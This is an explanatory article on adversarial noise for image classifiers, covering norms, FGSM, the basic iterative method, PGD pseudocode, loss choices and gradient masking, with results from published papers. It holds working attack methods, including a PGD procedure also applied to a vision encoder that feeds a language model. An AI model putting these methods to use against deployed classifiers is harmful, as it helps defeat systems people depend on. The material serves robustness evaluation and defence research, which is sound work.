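# Adversarial Noise in Image Classifiers and the Foolbox Library

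## What is adversarial noise?

Adversarial noise is a small change to an image, computed to make an image classifier mislabel it while a person still sees the same picture. Researchers also call the change a perturbation, and they call the altered image an adversarial example if the classifier mislabels it. The term "adversarial example" comes from a 2013 paper by researchers at Google, New York University and the University of Montreal. They found that they could compute such changes for deep neural networks, which had recently become the best image classifiers. Attacks on other kinds of classifier, especially spam filters, began about ten years earlier.

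NIST, the US standards institute, says machine learning systems remain vulnerable to attack. Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, classifies adversarial noise as a form of evasion, meaning an attack on a trained model through its inputs.

*Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) presents a Python library of the same name that generates adversarial noise with more than 15 attack methods. All of these methods use definitions of what a classifier computes, what its gradient is, and how to measure the size of a change to an image.

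### Images, scores and loss

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A grey image has one brightness value per pixel, so a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images, is a list of 784 values. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a 224-by-224-pixel colour image is a list of 150,528 values. Image files hold whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 to get a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Below, x stands for the whole list and xᵢ for one value in it.

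A classifier is a function from this list to one raw score per class. The scores are called logits. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the notation that much of the field uses: the network turns x into logits z, and a final step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities,

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₘ)),

which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The label is the class with the highest probability. Suppose a classifier knows three classes, cat, dog and ship, and gives a photograph of a cat the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the label is "cat".

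The loss is a number that is large when the output is far from the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. For the cat above, the loss is about 0.42. If a change to the image shifted the logits to 1.2, 1.6 and 0.1, the probability of "cat" would drop to 0.35, the loss would rise to 1.04, and the label would become "dog".

### Two gradients

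A neural network has many adjustable weights. During training, a program calculates how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, without changing the images.

An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes how fast the loss changes as each pixel value changes. The result is the input gradient, written ∇ₓL, which has one entry per pixel value. Both this gradient and the weight gradient come from backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers of the network. For the input gradient, the calculation continues back to the image.

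Writing δ for the noise, y for the correct label and gᵢ for the entries of the input gradient, Rauber and colleagues give the approximation on which gradient-based attacks rely:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + … + δₙgₙ.

If the gradient of the loss with respect to a pixel is 3, raising that pixel's value by 0.01 adds roughly 0.03 to the loss. This approximation holds only near the input x, so many attacks recompute the gradient after each small step.

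### Measuring the noise

If the size of the change were unlimited, an attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of a dog, and the label "dog" would be correct. The definition therefore needs a measure of size, and researchers use four, called norms. The table shows all four for two noises on an image of four pixel values.

| Norm | What it measures | Noise A: 0.03, −0.04, 0, 0 | Noise B: 0.02, −0.02, 0.02, −0.02 |
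|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of values changed | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | Sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| L2 | Euclidean length: square root of the sum of squares | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| L∞ | Largest single change | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Noise B is larger by L0 and L1 but smaller by L2 and L∞. A claim that one attack finds smaller noise than another therefore means little without a stated norm. Conventions for L0 also differ. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once, however many of its three values change, while the Foolbox paper counts each changed value separately.

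Limiting different norms also produces noise that looks different. Biggio and Roli (2017) write in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, that limits on L2 or L∞ usually produce a faint change over the whole picture, whereas a limit on L1 produces a few strongly altered pixels, like grains of salt and pepper. None of the four norms measures what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change most of its values, but hardly anyone would notice. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and they use the norms because earlier work did.

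An attack's budget, ε, is the largest noise size it may use. A common budget for colour images is 8/255 in the L∞ norm, which lets each value move up or down by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps, or about 0.031 on the 0–1 scale. Dividing by 255 converts L1, L2 and L∞ sizes to the 0–1 scale, while L0 sizes stay the same because L0 is a count. It is easy to mix up the scales, and an L∞ budget of 8 does not limit the noise at all on an image whose values run from 0 to 1. Budgets in different norms are not comparable. If every value in a 224-by-224 colour image moves by 8/255, the L∞ size is 0.031 and the L2 size is about 12.2.

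### The two problems

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a comparison of more than 100 attack implementations, divide gradient-based attacks into two families. A fixed-budget attack seeks the most damaging noise within the budget:

maximise L(x + δ, y)
subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the noise in the chosen norm. A minimum-norm attack drops the budget and seeks the smallest noise that changes the label. With C(x) for the label that the classifier gives to x, the problem is:

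minimise ‖δ‖
subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

(Cinà and colleagues minimise a loss with the opposite sign, which is equivalent.) The last condition in both problems keeps the result a valid image, so a pixel value already at 1 cannot increase.

Researchers disagree about which problem makes the better test. Rauber and colleagues built Foolbox around the second, finding the smallest noise that changes the label. They consider the size of this noise the most comparable measure of robustness because it does not depend on a choice of ε. Biggio and Roli argue that such noise is good for studying how sensitive a classifier is, but that it only just moves the image across the boundary between two classes, whereas a real attacker would use the whole budget to get a confident wrong answer. Their objection matters in security, but for counting wrong labels the two problems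 give much the same information. An image withstands all noise of size up to ε exactly when the smallest noise that changes its label is larger than ε, so the number of wrong labels at any budget can be calculated from the smallest noise for each test image.

In practice, no search can guarantee finding the perturbation that most increases a large network's loss, because the loss is too irregular a function. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under attack at a stated norm and budget. If a classifier gets 95 of 100 images right, and 40 of those stay right under an L∞ attack at 8/255, its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 40%. Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the classifier, and a better attack can only lower it.

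An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a chosen label t, so the condition for success changes from C(x + δ) ≠ y to C(x + δ) = t. Carlini and Wagner point out that an untargeted attack can be made by running a targeted attack for every wrong class and keeping the image closest to the original. In some older security papers, a "targeted" attack is one that singles out particular users or files, whatever the wrong label.

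Finally, attacks differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients with respect to the input. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, either scores or only labels. Biggio and Roli add that even black-box attackers have some knowledge, since anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and can guess what kind of pictures it was trained on.

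### From spam filters to photographs

The minimum-norm problem first appeared in work on email. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues studied a spammer who knows exactly how a filter works. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which in effect adds up a weight for each feature of a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Each change to the message costs the spammer something, and Dalvi and colleagues showed how to compute the set of changes that brings the total below the threshold at the lowest total cost. Their spammer makes the changes only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth.

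Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, dropped the assumption that the attacker has full knowledge of the filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, then added words typical of legitimate mail to blocked spam. Without feedback from the filter, adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam through. When the attacker could send test messages and see which ones the filter stopped, 30 words were enough to get half through.

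These filters were linear, meaning that each word changes the total by a fixed amount regardless of the other words. For some years researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. Biggio and Roli quote a 2013 study of malicious PDF files by Šrndić and Laskov, whose most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of the files against a nonlinear classifier. Šrndić and Laskov credited the classifier's complicated internal transformation, which they thought was hard to invert. However, their strategy was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio and Roli recall that this study led them to ask how to design an attack for nonlinear classifiers, and that the answer was to use the gradient, which gives the direction of fastest change for any smooth function.

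Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first attacked a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s, using an MNIST image of a 3. They limited the total change to 5,000 brightness steps (an L1 distance of about 19.6 on the 0–1 scale), made in increments of 10. The classifier came to label the image a 7, although it only weakly resembled one.

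Biggio and colleagues then attacked classifiers that detect PDF malware by counting keywords in a file. The attack could only add keywords, since removing them tends to break the file. Between 5 and 10 additions were enough to get malicious files past a linear classifier almost every time. A nonlinear support vector machine took somewhat more additions to evade. Neural networks looked much safer, but this was because their output was nearly flat around most of the malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. The search worked again once they added a term that drew each file towards known harmless ones. Researchers now use the term gradient masking for cases like this, where adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients mislead attacks.

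In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). According to Biggio and Roli, they were studying what deep networks had learned, without an attacker in mind. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a different class. They expected visible changes to the object or its background, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

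"Intriguing properties of neural networks" approximately solves the targeted minimum-norm problem in the L2 norm, using a standard optimisation method and keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. The paper tests this on several small MNIST classifiers; on AlexNet, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes; and on QuocNet, a very large network trained on YouTube images. It reports the size of the noise as the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, which gives a typical change per value. The average over 64 images was 0.0065 for AlexNet, less than two of the 255 brightness steps. For the MNIST classifiers, the averages ranged from 0.058 to 0.14, or about 15 to 36 steps.

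Given the gap between those figures, the usual description of adversarial noise as invisible fits the photographs well but the digits less so. The noise is often visible on the digits, though people can still read them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) included the same qualification in its summary of the findings, saying that the change was indistinguishable to the eye on some datasets, including ImageNet. It also highlighted evidence that the effect is not peculiar to one deep network. Simple classifiers with no hidden layers were vulnerable too, and different networks often mislabelled the same adversarial example.

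### Random noise, blur and poisoned data

Szegedy and colleagues also compared their adversarial noise with random noise on the MNIST digits. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white. People could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial noise with a typical change of about 0.06 brought accuracy down to zero. Zero accuracy was expected because the search had looked for images that the classifier gets wrong, but the adversarial noise was only about a sixteenth as large as the random noise.

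Adversarial noise differs from random noise in the direction of the change. Random noise changes some pixel values in ways that raise the loss and others in ways that lower it, so most of the effect cancels. A classifier that copes with random noise may therefore fail badly on adversarial noise of the same size. Lowd and Meek had found something similar in spam filters, where adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, while adding well-chosen words got it delivered.

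Ordinary corruptions such as blur and low contrast differ from adversarial noise because they come from poor lenses and bad light and are not fitted to a particular model. Foolbox includes tests for blur, contrast reduction and several kinds of random noise, each of which searches for the smallest amount that changes the label. Results on these tests can't replace results on adversarial noise, or vice versa. A moderate blur can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255, so a classifier that withstands all noise within that limit might still mislabel a blurred photograph.

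In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the resulting model makes mistakes on unaltered images. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) also used gradients, in this case to construct training examples that would raise a classifier's error rate. Poisoning is easiest to confuse with adversarial noise in the case of a backdoor, where the attacker trains a model to respond to a particular pattern. Biggio and Roli show a stop sign that such a model classifies as a speed limit sign when the pattern is on it. The altered sign may look like an adversarial example, but the pattern works only because the attacker trained the model to respond to it. Adversarial noise requires no access to the training data and works on models trained on clean data.

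## How does a gradient produce noise that stays within a size limit?

The input gradient measures how fast the loss changes with each pixel value. The attacker must still decide how much to change each of thousands of values while keeping the noise within the size limit. The simplest attack computes the noise in one step from a single gradient. Stronger attacks take many small steps, compute a new gradient at each one, and bring the noise back within the limit whenever it exceeds it.

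### The fast gradient sign method

Near the original image, noise δ raises the loss by roughly δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + … + δₙgₙ, where the gᵢ are the entries of the input gradient. An L∞ budget lets every δᵢ take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others do, so the attacker can maximise each product separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. This gives

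δ = ε · sign(g),

where sign(g) is +1, −1 or 0 for each pixel value. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced this rule as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It needs one pass of backpropagation per image. Each product now equals ε|gᵢ|, so the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, as *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) spells out.

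FGSM ignores the sizes of the gradient's entries. It changes a pixel value with a gradient of 0.001 as much as one with a gradient of 3, because an L∞ limit applies to each pixel value separately, so changing one doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

Under an L2 budget, by contrast, a large change to one value leaves less for the rest. For noise of a fixed Euclidean length, the sum is largest when the noise points in the same direction as the gradient:

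δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂.

The predicted rise is then ε times the Euclidean length of the gradient. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this form as the "Fast Gradient L2" method. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes another variant that uses the gradient without rescaling it. Under an L1 limit, the best single step changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient, by the full amount allowed. This fits the tendency of L1 limits to produce a few strongly altered pixels.

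Suppose an image has four pixel values and the gradient of the loss is 3, −1, 0.5, 0. With an L∞ budget of 0.01, FGSM gives the noise 0.01, −0.01, 0.01, 0, and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.045. This noise has a Euclidean length of about 0.0173. If the attacker uses that length as an L2 budget, the best noise is about 0.0162, −0.0054, 0.0027, 0, and the predicted rise is 0.055. That rise is larger, but the change to the first pixel exceeds the L∞ limit of 0.01.

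For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong label t and moves in the direction that lowers it:

δ = −ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)).

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability for the image. They did this because ImageNet has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. Targeting the least likely class produces mistakes such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane.

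Finally, the attacker clips the altered image to valid pixel values, setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Clipping can only bring a value closer to its original, so the noise stays within its size limit, but it may remove some of the planned change. On MNIST digits, where nearly every value is close to 0 or 1, clipping removes most of any change that would push a value out of this range.

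### A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs

The arithmetic is easy to check with a linear classifier. Suppose it has 3,072 inputs, one for each value in a 32-by-32-pixel colour image. It multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score, and outputs class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. Every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02. An image of class A has a score of 1.0, and its pixel values are all far enough from 0 and 1 that clipping has no effect.

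To lower the score, FGSM moves each pixel value against the sign of its weight. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.0314, changing each value lowers the score by 0.0314 × 0.02, or about 0.00063. Changing all 3,072 values lowers it by about 1.93, from 1.0 to −0.93, and the label becomes B. A budget of about 4.2/255 would be enough to bring the score to zero.

If every value still moves by 8/255 but a coin toss decides each direction, the average effect on the score is zero and the standard deviation is 0.0314 × 0.02 × √3072, or about 0.035. The sign noise has an effect about 55 times larger, although the two noises have the same size in all four norms. Random noise would have to land nearly 29 standard deviations from the average to flip the label, which in practice never happens. For one standard deviation to equal the score, ε would have to be about 0.9, almost the whole range from black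 to white.

FGSM is exact for this classifier, in that no other noise within the budget lowers the score further. Because a lower score always means a higher loss, the same noise also raises the loss as much as the budget allows, even though the loss is curved and the first-order approximation underestimates the increase. If the model turns its score s into a probability with the logistic function, its loss is log(1 + exp(−s)), which rises here from 0.31 to 1.26, whereas the approximation predicts 0.83.

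### The first experiments

The best-known picture of adversarial noise comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After FGSM noise with an ε of 0.007 was added, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. GoogLeNet converts pixel values to its own scale, on which this ε corresponds to the smallest brightness step of an 8-bit image. The network labelled the sign pattern alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, so the noise did not just contain a picture of a gibbon.

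The panda is a single image, and the error rates over whole test sets are better evidence:

| Images | Classifier | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3s and 7s only | Logistic regression | 0.25 | 99% | Not given |
| MNIST | Softmax classifier without hidden layers | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

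CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. A maxout network is a neural network whose hidden units each output the largest of several weighted sums. The logistic regression model misclassified only 1.6% of unaltered 3s and 7s.

The budgets in the table are much larger than the panda's. On MNIST, 0.25 is about 64 brightness levels, eight times the now common budget of 8/255. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy defended it by arguing that people can still read the digits easily because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink. The CIFAR-10 budget is on a different scale because preprocessing had given the pixel values a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. These results show that one quick step can defeat quite different classifiers, but not how much noise each classifier can withstand.

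A larger budget does not always make FGSM more effective. Kurakin and colleagues used it to attack Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, on all 50,000 validation images, with budgets from 2 to 128 brightness steps. Even the smallest budgets halved the accuracy of the network's first choice. Accuracy then stayed about the same up to a budget of 32 steps, and fell towards zero only as the noise made the pictures unrecognisable to people.

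### Why one step can fail

FGSM uses the gradient at the original image to move all the way to the size limit. If the loss is curved, the gradient may change long before the noise reaches that limit.

Two pixel values are enough to see this. Let a and b be the changes to them, and suppose that the loss is

L = 2 + 20a + 10b − 1000ab.

The last term makes the effect of changing one value depend on the other. At the original image, where a and b are zero, the gradient is 20 for a and 10 for b. Both are positive, so FGSM raises both values by the full budget of 0.03. The first-order approximation gives a loss of 2.9, but the last term subtracts 0.9, so the actual loss is 2.0, the same as for the original image.

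Now let the attacker take steps of 0.01, recompute the gradient after each one, and cut back any change larger than 0.03:

| Steps taken | a | b | Gradient for a | Gradient for b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 10 | −10 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0 | 20 | −20 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 30 | −20 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 40 | −20 | 3.0 |
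| 6 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 50 | −20 | 3.2 |

After two steps the gradient for b has changed sign, so b reverses direction and ends at the opposite limit. The final loss of 3.2 is the highest possible within the size limit.

Real networks vary in how curved their loss is. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) measures this with gradient alignment, which is close to 1 when the gradient keeps its direction around an image and close to 0 when nearby gradients are unrelated. As one network trained on FGSM images, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass through the training data. At the same time, a gap opened between the losses reached by FGSM and a multi-step attack.

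The budget ε also affects how well a single step works, because the gradient has less room to change over a short step. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compares noise from FGSM and a seven-step attack on vision transformers, a newer type of image network. The two were similar at small budgets, but as ε grew, their directions diverged and FGSM became the weaker attack.

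### The basic iterative method

Kurakin and colleagues turned the repeated step into an attack called the basic iterative method. It starts from the original image. In each iteration, the attacker computes the input gradient at the current, already altered image, moves every pixel value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and then clips the result. On the 0–1 scale, the clipping rule for a pixel value with original xᵢ and current value x′ᵢ is

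min(1, xᵢ + ε, max(0, xᵢ − ε, x′ᵢ)).

The rule enforces both limits at once. With a budget of 0.03, for example, a value that started at 0.98 must stay between 0.95 and 1.

Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one brightness level and set the number of iterations to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, where ε is the size limit in brightness levels. For a limit of 8, this gives ten iterations. A pixel value whose gradient never changes sign reaches the limit after eight, and the other two leave some room for values that reverse direction. They chose the formula by rule of thumb, to let the noise reach the limit while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

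On Inception v3, the iterative method caused more errors than FGSM at size limits below 48 brightness levels, and its finer noise left the pictures recognisable. Larger limits did not make it more effective. The targeted version, aimed at the least likely class, made the network mislabel most images even at fairly small limits. Kurakin and colleagues stressed that none of these methods guarantees a wrong label for any particular image.

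### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described this kind of search as projected gradient descent (PGD), a general method for optimising a function within a limited region. It is called "descent" even though the attack climbs the loss, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. In practice, the main change from the basic iterative method is that PGD starts at a random point within the budget and can restart from others.

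For an untargeted L∞ attack with step size α, T steps and R starts, the procedure is:

```
best = x
repeat R times:
    δ = random value between −ε and ε for each pixel value   # random start
    δ = clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x                                # valid pixels
    repeat T times:
        g = input gradient of the loss at x + δ
        δ = δ + α · sign(g)                                  # step
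        δ = clip(δ, −ε, ε)                                   # projection
        δ = clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x                            # valid pixels
        if the classifier mislabels x + δ:
            return x + δ                                     # success
    if the loss at x + δ is higher than at best:
        best = x + δ
return best                                                  # no success
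```

Projection means moving to the nearest point that the budget allows. Under an L∞ limit, this is clipping each change to the range from −ε to ε. Under an L2 limit, if the Euclidean length of the noise is greater than ε, the attacker multiplies all the changes by ε/‖δ‖₂. Each step also changes to a move of distance α along g/‖g‖₂, as in the L2 form of FGSM. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) uses this L2 version. In a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for label t, subtracts the step instead of adding it, and succeeds if the classifier gives the label t.

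The procedure above stops as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label, which is enough for measuring robust accuracy. Many implementations instead run all T steps and check the label at the end. An attacker who wants the most confident mistake has to continue after the first wrong label.

Random starts help when the gradient at the original image is misleading. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports sharp curvature very close to the original images, which can hide the direction of steepest ascent. It proposes a fast attack that uses part of the budget on a random step and the rest on a single gradient step. The paper reports that the random step strengthened the attack on every model tested. Mądry and colleagues found mixed results on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 8/255, adding the random step reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 32.7% to 25.1%. On a network trained to resist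 PGD, it weakened the attack, raising accuracy from 56.1% to 60.3%.

Some attacks need a random start. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) applies PGD to a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers for a language model to use. The attacker maximises the mean squared difference between the encoder's outputs for the altered and original images. With no noise, this difference is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and a search that began at the original image would never move.

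The large CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues, which differ only in their training images, show how much the extra steps add. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network labelled correctly. The attacks had an L∞ limit of 8/255.

| Training images | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Altered by FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
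| Altered by PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

The network in the middle row labelled FGSM images more accurately than unaltered ones, so a test with FGSM alone would have made it look almost perfectly robust. Yet seven PGD steps reduced its accuracy to zero. Mądry and colleagues concluded that it had overfitted to the narrow set of images that FGSM produces.

More recent networks show the same gap between one-step and multi-step attacks. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026), FGSM reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network from 80.10% to 52.46%, and PGD reduced it to 9.67%. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, FGSM reduced accuracy from 80.00% to 46.78%, and PGD reduced it to 5.12%. PGD had the larger effect even though the paper's signal-to-noise figures imply that the FGSM noise was about 15 times as strong. According to *Adversarial Robustness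 of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), PGD was still the standard attack for testing defences.

### Do different starts end in the same place?

A search that only increases the loss can get stuck at a local maximum, where every small move lowers the loss although it is higher elsewhere. In the example with two pixel values, this happens if the search starts at a = −0.02 and b = 0.025. The gradient there is −5 for a and 30 for b, so a falls and b rises until both reach their limits. The loss at that corner is 2.6, and the search can't reach the opposite corner, where the loss is 3.2.

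An image can have thousands of pixel values, so the loss could have an enormous number of local maxima where PGD might get stuck. To check how much these matter, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This held for both ordinary networks and networks trained on PGD examples, though the PGD-trained networks had much lower losses.

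Mądry and colleagues measured the distances between the runs' end points and found them about as far apart as random points within the budget, so the runs had not all found the same noise. The loss dipped along a straight line between two end points, which showed that they were separate peaks, though similar in height. The researchers conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients of the loss would find much better noise than PGD does, but granted that isolated higher peaks might exist.

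Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found networks on which the starting point mattered a great deal. They tested two defences used during training, logit squeezing, which penalises large logits, and clean logit pairing, which penalises differences between the logits of different images. The table shows percentage accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images at an L∞ budget of 0.3. The last two columns use 200 steps of about 0.2.

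| Training method | 40 steps of 0.01, one start | 200 steps, one start | 200 steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| PGD examples | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |

Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that the logit penalties had produced surfaces with many local maxima. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to a high loss. Both defences had therefore appeared robust because of gradient masking.

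The two findings are compatible. Mądry and colleagues looked at how losses were distributed for a handful of images on networks without such penalties, but robust accuracy depends on the single best start for each image. If one start in 1,000 succeeds, 20 runs have about a 2% chance of finding the adversarial example, and 10,000 runs are almost certain to find it. Such a rare success hardly shows in a plot of typical losses, but the image then counts as misclassified when robust accuracy is calculated.

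Even on networks trained with PGD, restarts lower the measured accuracy by a few points. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their own MNIST network, going from one start to 20 reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4% with 40 steps, and from 91.8% to 89.3% with 100 steps. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% under a 100-step attack from a single start. An outside test with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts reduced it to 52.9%, but used only 1,000 of the test images, so part of the difference may come from the choice of images.

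Fewer restarts may be enough for comparing models. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) repeats its PGD attacks on vision transformers and on CLIP, a model that links images with text, using three random starts per image. The attacks succeeded more often than before, but the same models were still more vulnerable.

### Cross-entropy or logit difference

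PGD can increase any function of the classifier's output that has a gradient. Cross-entropy is the usual choice, but it depends only on the probability of the correct class, whereas the attacker wants to change the label, which depends on which class has the highest probability. Suppose one noise gives a cat photograph the probabilities 0.40 for "cat", 0.30 for "dog" and 0.30 for "ship", and another gives it 0.45, 0.55 and 0. Cross-entropy is higher for the first noise (0.92 against 0.80), but only the second changes the label.

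The alternative is to maximise the largest wrong logit minus the correct logit:

maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ − zᵧ.

Researchers often call this logit difference the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner. It is positive exactly when the classifier gives a wrong label. In the cat example, it is −0.29 for the first noise and 0.20 for the second.

Cross-entropy has a more serious problem with very confident classifiers. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out its input gradient:

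∇ₓL = −(1 − pᵧ)∇ₓzᵧ + Σᵢ≠ᵧ pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ.

If the probability of the correct class is close to 1, all the others are close to 0, and every term of the gradient is nearly zero. An attack that uses only the gradient's signs can still work with tiny values, but computers store numbers with limited precision, so a small enough probability is rounded to exactly zero. The sign is then also zero, and the pixel does not change.

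This can happen without any change in the labels. The earlier classifier gave a cat photograph the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. If all its logits are multiplied by 200, "cat" is still the highest, but it leads "dog" by 200 instead of 1. The probability of "dog" is then about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Cross-entropy no longer gives the attacker a direction, although the classifier is as easy to fool as before.

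Croce and Hein found this effect in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its input gradient was zero, and PGD with cross-entropy hardly worked. When they divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, PGD worked much better and the measured robust accuracy fell sharply.

In a comparison of losses on 43 models trained for L∞ robustness, the attack was a PGD variant that keeps some momentum from earlier steps. With steps of ε/4, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under cross-entropy and 50.42% under the logit difference. On models trained for L2 robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

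The logit difference also grows with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could still cause numerical trouble. Croce and Hein proposed dividing it by the gap between the highest and the third-highest logit. For the cat photograph this gives −1.0/1.9, or about −0.53, both before and after the multiplication by 200. On average their loss did about as well as the plain logit difference (50.47%). But the logit difference did much worse on some models, leaving robust accuracy up to 21 points higher, and it never beat their loss by more than 5 points.

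Cross-entropy can still be the stronger choice on networks whose gradients have not vanished. On the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples, accuracy fell to 45.8% after 20 steps with cross-entropy and to 46.8% after 30 steps with the logit difference. Trying both takes little extra computation and shows which works better on a given network.

The two losses are also closely related. Cross-entropy for the correct label is −zᵧ + log Σ exp(zᵢ), and a targeted attack on class t maximises zₜ − log Σ exp(zᵢ). Adding the two cancels the logarithms and leaves zₜ − zᵧ, which is the logit difference if t is the strongest wrong class. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) points out this identity and proposes using the difference between the two classes' probabilities instead of their logits, which amounts to a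 weighted mixture of the targeted and untargeted losses.

### Step size and number of steps

The steps have to be large or numerous enough for the noise to reach any value the budget allows. From a random start, a pixel value may have to cross the whole range from −ε to ε, a distance of 2ε. The 40-step MNIST attack of Mądry and colleagues used steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3, so a value could move at most 0.4, while the full range was 0.6. This may partly explain why 100 steps did better than 40, and why Mosbach and colleagues found much larger steps more effective on the networks with logit penalties.

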